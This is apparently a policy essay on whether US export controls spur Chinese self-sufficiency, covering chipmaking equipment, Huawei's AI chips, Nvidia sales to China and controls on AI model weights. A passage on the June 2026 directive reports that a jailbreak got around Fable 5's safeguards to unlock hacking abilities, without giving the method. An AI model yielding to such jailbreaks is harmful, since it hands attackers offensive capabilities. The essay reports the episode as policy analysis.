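It's less clear how much of this NUDT would have done anyway. The Next Platform's *China Intercepts U.S. Restrictions with Homegrown Supercomputer Chips* inferred that the accelerator must already have been in development, because NUDT expected to have it within a year. The accelerator took longer, which weakens the inference. Scientific Computing World thought the ban had encouraged Chinese accelerators. Both could be right, because NUDT had been designing processors since the early 2000s, and the ban gave one of them the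 place in a flagship machine that would otherwise have gone to Intel.

### Turkish drones

Turkey is an American ally, not a rival, but people often cite its drones as another case of backfire. It asked to buy armed drones from the United States, but opposition in Congress stopped the sale. The Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2 first flew in 2014, fired a guided weapon in tests at the end of 2015 and later sold widely abroad.

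In Turkey too, domestic work began before the American refusal. Turkey ordered the development of its own surveillance drone, the Anka, in 2004, and the company behind the TB2 was supplying small drones to the Turkish army before 2010. The refusal probably made an armed version more urgent. The early TB2 also depended on foreign parts, including a Canadian targeting camera that Turkey had to replace after Canada suspended exports in 2020. The United States had refused to sell a finished weapon while other countries kept supplying components, which helps a country trying to build its own.

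### Who the customer is

Allen argues that sales would not have changed China's plans. If the United States offered China nuclear submarines, he says, China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own shipyards. He thinks Beijing regards chipmaking equipment the same way.

He is probably right about Beijing, but only navies buy submarines, and the government that wants self-sufficiency also decides what its navy buys. Supercomputers and military drones are similar. Chip factories are commercial buyers, and for years they mostly passed over SMEE's machines even though the state supported the company. Governments start programs to build substitutes whether or not anyone denies them the product. Denial probably matters more for whether commercial customers use the substitutes.

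### Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market

If that is right, the effect should appear in what Chinese chip factories buy. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by a different team from Allen's, says that despite state support from 2014 onward, the domestic share of these purchases stayed low through 2021 because few customers wanted Chinese machines, and then rose quickly.

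| Year | Chinese share of chipmaking equipment bought in China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2022 controls | 10–15% | CSIS localization paper |
| 2023 | 9.6% | Allen |
| 2023 | About 15% | Bernstein, cited by Allen |
| 2024 | 25% | CSIS localization paper |
| 2025 | 35% | CSIS localization paper |

The share either more than doubled or nearly quadrupled in two years, depending on which 2023 figure is used. Allen does not explain why his estimate is lower than Bernstein's, but his covers all customers operating in China, which would include foreign-owned factories that buy mostly foreign machines. If those factories made a third of all purchases and bought nothing Chinese, excluding them would raise his figure from 9.6% to 14.4%. The two estimates may also treat Naura differently, since about 18% of its revenue comes from solar and battery equipment. Allen's sources also leave out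 any equipment that Huawei's subsidiaries make for Huawei's own network of factories, so the true share was probably somewhat higher.

The domestic share also depends on imports. Suppose Chinese toolmakers sell $5 billion of equipment while chipmakers import $45 billion, for a domestic share of 10%. If chipmakers finish stockpiling and cut imports to $30 billion, the share rises to 14% even though Chinese toolmakers' sales haven't changed. This could explain part of the increase after 2023, but the share could not have reached 35% without growth in those sales.

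Most of that growth seems to be in equipment for older chips. Naura, for example, reportedly supplies 60% of certain furnaces on SMIC's 28 nm lines. The CSIS localization paper says the 35% share beat Beijing's 2025 target of 30%. But the 30% target in the 2015 roadmap, as Allen lists it, applied to equipment for 14 to 20 nm chips, so a 35% share of all equipment doesn't show that China met it. China missed its broader goal of making 70% of the chips it uses by the end of 2025, reaching about 30%.

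### What design-out can and can't show

Many American toolmakers told CSIS that their sales in China were still rising because the Chinese industry was growing so fast, but would have risen much more if customers had not been replacing American equipment. The companies estimated these lost sales themselves, and they have an interest in looser controls. Still, an American company can lose market share in China while reporting record revenue there.

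Beijing also ordered some Chinese buyers to avoid foreign chips. In May 2023 it barred operators of key infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*. The following year it reportedly told telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. The controls may have prompted such orders, but Beijing had been pressing companies to buy Chinese chips for decades. We therefore can't tell from a falling American share alone whether customers switched because they feared US restrictions or because Beijing told them to.

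The localization paper still concludes that the controls "clearly" accelerated China's drive for self-sufficiency. Allen, more cautiously, accepts that the controls made Chinese companies and officials want domestic equipment more, but says that wanting it doesn't make them able to build it. The sales figures support the localization paper on how fast Chinese factories adopted domestic tools, but provide little evidence on whether the best Chinese tools reached a given level of quality any sooner.

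### Research spending and the Bernstein review

Research spending is a closer measure of effort. In Allen's figures for the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers, it began growing rapidly in 2015, three years before the ZTE ban. If the controls had caused that growth, it should have started in 2018 or 2022 instead.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because growth rates usually fall as companies get bigger. A company that raises its spending from $100 million to $150 million has grown by only half, but it has added five times as much as one that doubles from $10 million to $20 million. The data also leave out SMEE and Huawei, even though the controls did more to push Huawei into toolmaking than any other company.

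Bernstein's 2024 review was more optimistic about China's roadmap targets for chip design and manufacturing than about those for equipment and materials. Allen concludes from it that technical and market complexity predicted progress better than export controls did. But the review covers only four broad segments, which depend on each other. Chinese manufacturers made much of their progress using foreign machines, so their success depended partly on what the controls allowed.

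### What happens to companies on the lists

Economists have tried to get better evidence by following individual companies. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a revised version of their paper on American suppliers' caution, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) linked 92 restricted Chinese organizations to supply-chain records. They compared suppliers and customers affected by a listing with similar unaffected firms, from three years before the listing to three years after.

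The restricted Chinese companies dropped American suppliers and added Chinese ones, leaving their total number of suppliers not significantly changed. Their existing suppliers in other foreign countries also earned more revenue, especially those in countries allied with the United States. Sales by these allied companies would have reduced the need for Chinese replacements.

The main weakness for this question is that the data show how many suppliers a company has but not how good their products are. A Chinese company that replaces an excellent American valve with a mediocre Chinese one still has one valve supplier. The study also covers only the 92 of 732 listed organizations that appear in a commercial supply-chain database.

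The American suppliers lost business and mostly did not find new customers at home or in friendly countries. Their revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%. Their share prices fell by an average of 2.5% after adjusting for market movements, which Crosignani and colleagues scale up to a total loss of $130 billion. Their investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly. The study doesn't measure the suppliers' research spending, which matters more for whether the United States keeps its lead. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, does model research spending, but three of its four scenarios assume that American chip companies lose 25%, 50% or all of their Chinese revenue.

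*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares 149 Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar unlisted ones from 2012 to 2024. The listed companies survived, but listing reduced their revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%. It had no significant effect on the ratio the study used to judge whether a company could pay its debts.

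The method partly guarantees the survival result, because the sample includes only companies that reported at least three years of results after their listing. That rule also excludes every company listed in 2023 and 2024. Chinese output could be unchanged even if a listed company lost business, because its customers may have moved to an unlisted Chinese competitor, or the company may have moved work to a new subsidiary. In the first case, the comparison could also exaggerate the damage, because the competitor might be one of the benchmark companies.

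### More research, fewer foreign patents

Albertson and colleagues cite four recent papers, by Shen, Anwar, He, Hu and their coauthors, which found that listing increased innovation by measures such as patent filings and research intensity. Research intensity usually means research spending divided by revenue, so it can mislead here. If revenue falls by 58% and research spending stays the same, intensity rises by a factor of about 2.4. Liu and colleagues' finding on the 2007 rule is more convincing because it is about the amount firms spent, which rose by 49%.

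With patents, the answer depends on where companies file them. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compared patent applications in fields affected by American restrictions with those in other fields, before and after the restrictions. American applications in China fell by 12% to 40% in the affected fields. Chinese applications also fell in all overseas markets. The paper suggests that Chinese companies that had hoped to sell to Americans had less reason to innovate.

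The fall in Chinese patent applications abroad may not contradict the studies showing more Chinese patents. A company that makes a replacement for an American part and expects to sell it only in China has little reason to patent it in Europe. Applications would rise at home and fall abroad if Chinese engineers were putting more work into replacing foreign products and less into competing with them overseas. But applications abroad may also have fallen just because Chinese companies expected less foreign business and saved the filing fees.

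The best evidence that export restrictions can lead to commercial success for the industries they hit comes from restrictions China imposed in 2010. During a dispute with Japan, it limited exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Albertson and colleagues cite a study by Alfaro and others which found that industries outside China that relied on rare earths then innovated and exported more. Exports are a better sign of success than patents because someone has to buy the product. But many of these industries were already world leaders, and they could look for ways to use less of a raw material, which is much easier than building a lithography machine.

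### Washington restricts what Beijing already wants

Governments don't choose what to restrict at random, which is a problem for nearly all of these comparisons. Washington restricts technologies because they matter militarily or economically, and Beijing funds them for the same reasons. China's 2006 science plan already called for self-sufficiency in chips. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the broad controls on chipmaking tools.

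Suppose research spending grows by 30% a year in industries Beijing favors and by 10% in those it neglects. If Washington restricts only the favored industries, spending will grow 20 percentage points faster in the restricted industries than in the unrestricted ones, even if the controls have no effect.

Good studies check for this by comparing restricted and unrestricted companies in the years before a restriction. If the two groups were on similar paths until then, state favor is less likely to explain a later difference. Both Crosignani and colleagues and Albertson and colleagues ran such checks and found no worrying trends. But the checks can't rule out a change that coincides with the listing. Washington may list a company that is about to become important, just as Beijing is about to give it more money. Matching companies by size and industry doesn't help much, because two companies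 of the same size can differ greatly in their importance to both governments.

Difficulty creates a bias in the opposite direction, as it does with lithography. Washington tends to restrict products that are hard to make, so comparing them with solar cells may understate how much denial spurs rivals to build substitutes. Nobody knows which bias is larger, and it probably varies from one comparison to the next.

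The more useful evidence therefore comes from within a single priority industry. Beijing wanted Chinese-made chipmaking tools in both 2015 and 2025, and Chinese companies were making some throughout. Chinese chip factories bought few of them for most of that decade, then many more after the broad controls. Better machines and stricter orders from Beijing must account for some of the change, but it is hard to believe they would have persuaded so many factories to switch so quickly if American suppliers had still looked reliable.

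## Would selling AI chips to China slow its own chip industry?

Chinese factories began buying domestic chipmaking tools seriously only after American suppliers had started to look unreliable. Resuming American chip sales might therefore take business back from Chinese chipmakers. In 2025 and 2026, the US government allowed Nvidia to sell some of its AI chips to China again, and there is no sign that investment in Chinese chips fell. But the Chinese government let in few of these chips, so the episode is weak evidence about the effect of a large, dependable supply.

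### What sales are supposed to achieve

Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, argued that continuing to sell AI chips to China would preserve American leadership and keep Chinese customers reliant on American technology, according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026).

Much of that reliance comes from software. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through its CUDA platform, and a program tuned for CUDA needs rework before it runs well on Huawei's Ascend chips. For years most companies tuned the software that runs their models to CUDA, which left Ascend with high barriers and slow returns, as Chu (2026) explains in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in the state-run Global Times. If Chinese engineers keep writing for CUDA, Huawei has fewer users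 to find faults in its software. CNAS's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (2025) quotes some proponents of chip sales, who hope Chinese developers will stay "addicted to the American technology stack".

ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (spring 2025) raises the same concern as Huang about handing Chinese competitors a protected market, and adds that American chip companies need foreign revenue to pay for their next products. Losing that revenue seems less of a worry for AI chips than for most products. Allen (2025), in *China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, cites a forecast that five American companies would spend more than $450 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, so Nvidia is not short of customers at home.

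ITIF also points to Huawei's progress since it lost access to TSMC. Huawei moved production of its Ascend chips to mainland China, had an improved version by 2022 and was preparing another in 2025. But some of that progress still depended on chips made by TSMC. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, estimates that Huawei got around the controls and stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC-made Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Those dies kept production going in 2024 and 2025.

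In an article for the think tank CEPA, James Lewis uses historical cases to argue for selling. Besides satellites and drones, he cites encryption software. American companies were losing ground to foreign ones until Washington dropped its export restrictions in 1999, and afterward they won the market. That is the most encouraging precedent for resuming sales, but Nvidia's position in China is harder because the Chinese government limits what its customers can buy.

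### Submarines and AI chips

The best-known reply is Allen's point that Beijing would buy American nuclear submarines and still fund its own shipyards. He was making a comparison with chipmaking machines, but Beijing could also import AI chips and keep subsidizing its own chip industry.

The reply is weaker for AI chips because private companies buy most of them. Before the controls, those companies mostly chose Nvidia, so its sales probably kept business from Chinese suppliers for years. But Beijing can make private buyers behave more like a navy by deciding what they may import.

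Allen's testimony also shows that open sales of Nvidia's chips did not stop Huawei from designing a competitive AI chip. Huawei launched its first Ascend 910, made by TSMC, in mid-2019, and Nvidia didn't sell a data center chip made with a comparable process until 2020. By then, Beijing had ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to remove foreign technology within three years. Huawei was preparing to take that business when the 2020 rule set it back by cutting it off from TSMC.

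The case against selling also rests on what China would do with the chips. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* says that China already has the motive to catch up and that sales would provide the means. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was bans on advanced chips, never money. He also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results, because they had to train on weakened Nvidia chips. Chips can also end up with buyers Washington meant to exclude. In October 2026 a blacklisted Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s, according to procurement records.

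### What happened to the H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the American limits, but the government blocked its sale to China in April 2025. Nvidia said the block cost it $5.5 billion. When the administration allowed sales again that summer, it demanded 15% of the revenue from them.

After a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200 to China, and in January 2026 the administration began considering license applications case by case. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and those bound for China had to pass through the United States, where they were subject to a 25% tariff. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

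Beijing then held up the deliveries. Li (2026) reported in July, in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, that more companies had American licenses but hardly any had received chips. That month, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of the chips for training models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese chips for inference (running a trained model).

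The first H200s arrived in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

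On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had no current plans to resume, but she gave no reason. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, on how "national security dynamics" were changing Nvidia's market.

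Kress put licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter ending October 25. That seems too low to account for the roughly 600,000 H200s that two unnamed sources told Reuters are waiting in Hong Kong. Even at $25,000 each, the low end of Allen's price range for leading AI chips, $2.4 billion would buy only 96,000. Nvidia may have sold the rest in other quarters or through other buyers, or the sources' estimate may be too high.

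### Did orders for Chinese chips fall?

Chinese chipmakers' prospects seem to have improved in 2026, when they should have worsened if American supply was taking their business. In June, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that the two companies were set to dominate. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expected Chinese suppliers to leave very little of the market to the American companies Nvidia and AMD. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported that in September Huawei brought the training version of a future chip forward by three quarters and admitted that it couldn't meet demand. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) mentions a reported plan by DeepSeek to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips at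 one site.

These are forecasts, announcements and plans, not counts of orders. Even a good count might not have shown a fall, because Huawei was already selling everything it could make. Suppose Chinese companies want 3 million chips and Chinese factories can produce 1.5 million. Importing 1 million would shorten the queue, but the factories would still sell all their chips. Imports would reduce their sales only above 1.5 million.

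Beijing's rules made the H200 even less likely to compete with Huawei's chips. Those chips are better suited to inference than to training, and Beijing reserved the H200 for training. H200s bought on those terms fill a gap in what Huawei offers, so they improve Chinese AI while taking few customers from Huawei. That is close to the opposite of what supporters of the sales wanted.

They can reply that Beijing's caution supports their view. Chinese companies badly wanted the chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by late October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia chip that the controls allow, worth over $35 billion at list price. Beijing presumably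 keeps out chips its companies want this much because it believes imports would harm the domestic industry.

This suggests that Huang was right about what large sales would do to Huawei, but it also means that Washington can't bring about those sales alone. Beijing can let in enough chips to help its AI developers and stop before Chinese chipmakers lose orders. CNAS doubts that sales on such terms would keep China dependent, as does Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*.

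### Why the reversals were a weak experiment

A Chinese company deciding whether to move its software to Ascend has to consider whether Washington might cut off chip sales later, as well as what it allows now. Suppose the move costs $100 million and a cutoff would cost an unprepared company $1 billion. Moving is then worthwhile if the company thinks a cutoff is more than 10% likely. After Washington blocked a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, few buyers can have thought the risk was below 10%. Perry World House says a temporary pause in restrictions also gives Beijing no reason to stop its subsidies, because Beijing knows that Washington could restrict chips again at any time.

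The trial was also short. A chip factory takes years to plan, build and equip, so Huawei's 2026 output mostly reflects investment made before the H200 was on offer. The trial was small too, because Beijing let in so few chips.

A fair test of whether chip sales slow China's own industry would need several years of open sales, a Chinese government that let companies choose their suppliers, and an American promise of continued supply that those companies believed. The years before 2018 came closest, and Nvidia dominated the Chinese market then. Those conditions would be very hard to restore because buyers now know that the supply can stop.

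### What Huawei can make

Huawei is by far the most important Chinese alternative. SemiAnalysis estimated that it shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, forecasts 1.5 million for 2026, against about 6 million from Nvidia. On these figures, Huawei's output would roughly triple in two years.

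Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. By Epoch AI's estimate, the Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100 from 2022 and a seventh that of its B300. Huawei will produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Feith cites a lower estimate, 1% to 2%, because it compares Huawei with all American output. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay around four years behind until 2030.

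The Ascend 950 is apparently less powerful than the older Ascend 910C, which Epoch AI rates at 0.76 of an H100. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* predicted this drop from Huawei's published plans and suggested manufacturing trouble as a possible cause. The comparison slightly understates the new chip's capability, because Huawei redesigned its processors to do more of the lower-precision calculations that AI developers increasingly use.

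Huawei's chipmaker, SMIC, can't fit as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can because it lacks the best lithography machines. Huawei can make larger chips, but those cost more and have more defects. It has begun stacking processor dies in its phone chips but doesn't plan to do so in its Ascend line until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack them in 2028. Huawei also intends to connect 8,192 chips into one system, while Nvidia's fastest links join 72. Chips that are far apart in such a large system communicate more slowly, so using more chips doesn't fully make up for each one being weaker.

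The other limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips placed next to the processor to feed it data quickly. Epoch AI considers HBM the main bottleneck in Huawei's production. As of late November 2026, no Chinese company was making it in volume. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that Huawei was shipping chips with its own HBM but hadn't named who made it.

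In Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated how many Ascend chips the site in Inner Mongolia could run. They counted cooling units in satellite photographs to work out how much power the buildings could use, and concluded that it would run about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips, with the combined computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

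The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. One site is also a poor measure of China's total computing capacity, since the country could spread its chips over many smaller data centers. But Cottier and Bye searched widely and found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

### How far software can replace hardware

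On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published figures from a service that runs its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950 hardware. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the service was already handling substantial customer traffic. Over two hours, the average request contained about 98,000 tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. The median wait for the first token of the answer was 277 milliseconds, and the model then produced about 138 tokens a second.

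These are good speeds for such long requests, and DeepSeek got them largely by reusing earlier calculations. A model can store the intermediate calculations it makes when reading a text and use them again if the same text comes back. This happens constantly with AI agents, which go back over a long history at every step. *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), says that DeepSeek already had stored calculations for 97.2% of the input. The chips therefore had to process only about 2,800 new tokens per request instead of 98,000.

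DeepSeek also reduced the chips' idle time by preparing each batch of work while they were still processing the previous one. It rewrote calculations and data transfers to suit the Ascend's design.

Caching helps much less when a user submits a new document, and the model still has to generate the answer. Stored results also take up memory and must be moved between machines. Training is harder to move to Chinese chips than inference, because in inference the model stays fixed and engineers can tune the software around it. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will continue to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

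Efficient software doesn't close the gap with the United States either, since American companies can use it too. DeepSeek's code, for example, is free to download and also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chinese developers would need software 25 times as efficient as their competitors' to cancel out a 25-fold difference in hardware.

Better software can make a weaker chip good enough for a particular job. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the Chinese institute CCID, told Science and Technology Daily that Chinese chips could compete for mainstream work without matching the best foreign ones. Moving inference to them would also free the better chips for training new models. This split fits Beijing's plan for the H200 and weakens the argument for selling. DeepSeek has trained on Nvidia chips and now serves customers on Huawei's, so using American chips for one purpose evidently doesn't keep a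 company from switching to Chinese ones for another.

### The remote-access rule

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November 2026 rule on renting American chips abroad as the first policy response to the scandal around Huang. A Chinese spying operation had reportedly targeted him.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a license before shipping advanced AI chips to any data center they know will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data center that later starts serving such companies also needs a license. Those already serving them have 90 days from November 19 to get one. The bureau will decide case by case.

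Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, while training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips. Operators must add up the capacity of data centers that work together, but a Chinese company could apparently still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected ones, which would be more useful for inference than for training. The rule also exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by shopping sites and social media.

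A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that they will be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS threatens import restrictions and tighter controls against countries that tolerate evasion. The rule also formally withdraws the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced.

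The five countries' own cloud companies now face a delay that their American competitors avoid, so they have a reason to consider Chinese chips. TechNode reported in early December that Huawei's cloud business was offering its Ascend 950 service abroad. Huawei can't supply all its customers at home, so it probably won't take much of this market soon.

### What happens when the other routes close

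According to ServerNews, the South China Morning Post put China's access to foreign cloud services in 2026 at the equivalent of 1 million H100s. The table compares this with other sources of computing power. It counts each of Huawei's 1.5 million chips as between half and three quarters of an H100. It counts an H200 as one H100 because the two calculate at about the same speed.

| Source | H100s or equivalent | Estimate from |
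|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips, through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Feith |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 | AsiaOne |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 750,000 to 1.1 million | Somala and Bye |
| Foreign cloud services, 2026 | About 1 million | ServerNews |
| Foreign cloud services by the end of 2027, forecast before the new rule | 2.8 million | ServerNews |

Replacing all of Chinese companies' foreign cloud access would take about a year of Huawei's output, though they won't lose all of it, given the exemptions and possible licenses. But the rule also stops much of the growth they expected, and 1.8 million more H100s by the end of 2027 is a lot of demand to shift to other suppliers. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, describes Huawei as the main company left to meet that demand as Washington acts against smuggling and remote access at the same time.

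For the next year or two, most of that demand will probably raise prices and lengthen queues. Huawei can't make many more chips without more factory capacity and more HBM, and the controls on chipmaking tools and memory restrict both. If those controls failed and SMIC could buy all the machines it wanted, closing the cloud route would help pay for a much larger Chinese chip industry. Even ITIF, which opposes broad chip bans, wants to keep the restrictions on the most advanced tools, because it is "easier to control the fishing rod than the fish".

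The software response can come much sooner. A company that can neither import Nvidia chips nor rent them abroad has a strong reason to make its programs run on Ascend, and DeepSeek has just given it working code to start from. If Washington later reopened sales, the company might well buy Nvidia chips again, but it would no longer depend on them in the way Huang meant.

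## Does the same reasoning hold for AI models and their weights?

Rivals need years to imitate a chip or a chipmaking machine, but an AI model's weights are only a very large file, so some controls on them are hopeless and others are easier to impose than any control on chips.

### What changes when the product is a file

Copying weights costs almost nothing. A smuggler who gets a thousand chips into China adds a little to the country's computing power and has to smuggle more chips to add more. But one stolen copy of a model's weights is as good as the original, so a control that stops nearly every theft can still fail completely. Weights are also easy to stockpile once a developer publishes them. Chinese chipmakers spent years buying machines ahead of expected bans, whereas anyone with a fast connection and a few large hard drives can store a published model in a day or so.

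*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that developers who release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, permanently lose the ability to monitor users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. A government that restricts chips late can still reduce next year's supply, but restricting a model's weights after publication achieves almost nothing for that model. Controls on weights therefore have to come before publication.

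Even when a model's weights are free to copy, running the model still requires chips. The Chinese company Moonshot AI recommends linking at least 64 AI processors to run Kimi K3, the open-weight model it released in July 2026. Controls on chips therefore limit how many people a copied model can serve.

Weights also lose their value quickly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer would need only an eighth as much after two years. Denying a rival one model therefore delays it by months, compared with the years gained so far by denying it EUV machines.

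A rival's response to being denied a model can outlast the denial, because its new data centers and engineers will still be there when the model is obsolete. Suppose a rival normally matches a new American model after six months. If fear of being cut off makes it invest enough to do so in four, every later denial will hold it back for four months instead of six. But a rival that relies on theft has to keep stealing, because stolen weights soon become outdated.

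Finally, a developer can keep the weights and sell access to the model over the internet. Unlike a toolmaker, it can cut off a customer's access at any time, and the customer has no machine to take apart. Selling first and restricting later is therefore less risky than with machines, but some risk remains because a customer can use the model's answers to train another model, a method called distillation.

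Customers can't stockpile access to an online service, and they lose all of it the day it stops. This gives the seller a lot of leverage, but it also gives careful customers a strong reason to arrange a fallback before anyone threatens to cut them off.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Washington first tried to control the weights themselves through the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, in its last days in office. The rule would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A closed model is one whose developer keeps its weights private.

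The rule also sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under an American arms embargo could get almost nothing, and all others faced caps on imported computing power. Allies in the middle tier were among its critics. In May 2025, before the main obligations took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

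The Diffusion Rule therefore provides no evidence about how rivals respond when a government withholds weights. Its approach suited weights, since it covered files that developers already kept private and excluded those that anyone could download. Foreign customers would have lost little from that part of the rule, so the allies' anger was probably mostly about the caps on chips.

### The June 2026 directive

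In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted access to AI models that were already in use. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and the more capable Mythos 5 to a limited group on June 9. On June 12 the department sent the company a letter requiring a license to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't quickly sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

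Woodward and Rogoyski cite lawyers who considered this the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model. Until then, foreigners' use of American software over the internet had generally not counted as an export.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials said that Amazon's experts had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. A senior official also complained that the company had not taken the problem seriously. A source close to Anthropic replied that the government's first call gave no details and only asked the company to take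 Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, previously known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It argued that new releases would essentially stop if officials applied the same standard to every company.

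Outsiders had trouble judging the dispute because they knew the letter's contents mostly secondhand. Tech Policy Press also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distill it. If so, the directive was partly an attempt to keep a technology from a rival, though the reasons officials gave publicly made it more like a product recall. Anthropic already did not sell its models in China, so most of the customers who lost access were Americans and their allies.

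Access came back in stages. On June 26 the department let approved organizations use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. It dropped the license requirement for both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic had trained a new safeguard that blocked the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.

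*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, takes the reversal as a sign that a restriction is hard to sustain when customers can get comparable models elsewhere. The availability of those models may have added to the pressure to reverse, but the government had asked for a fix and got one, which explains the timing at least as well.

The government also kept influencing model releases. That same month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

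### How allies responded

European politicians reacted within a day. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the shutdown a "wake-up call" and said a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said British hospitals had been testing the model. Rennolds (2026) collected these and similar statements in *'Wake-up call'*, and several of them called for more investment in homegrown technology.

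Meanwhile, allies tried to regain access to the American models. At a meeting of the Group of Seven on June 17, President Macron discussed with other leaders and AI executives how trusted partners might deploy them, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

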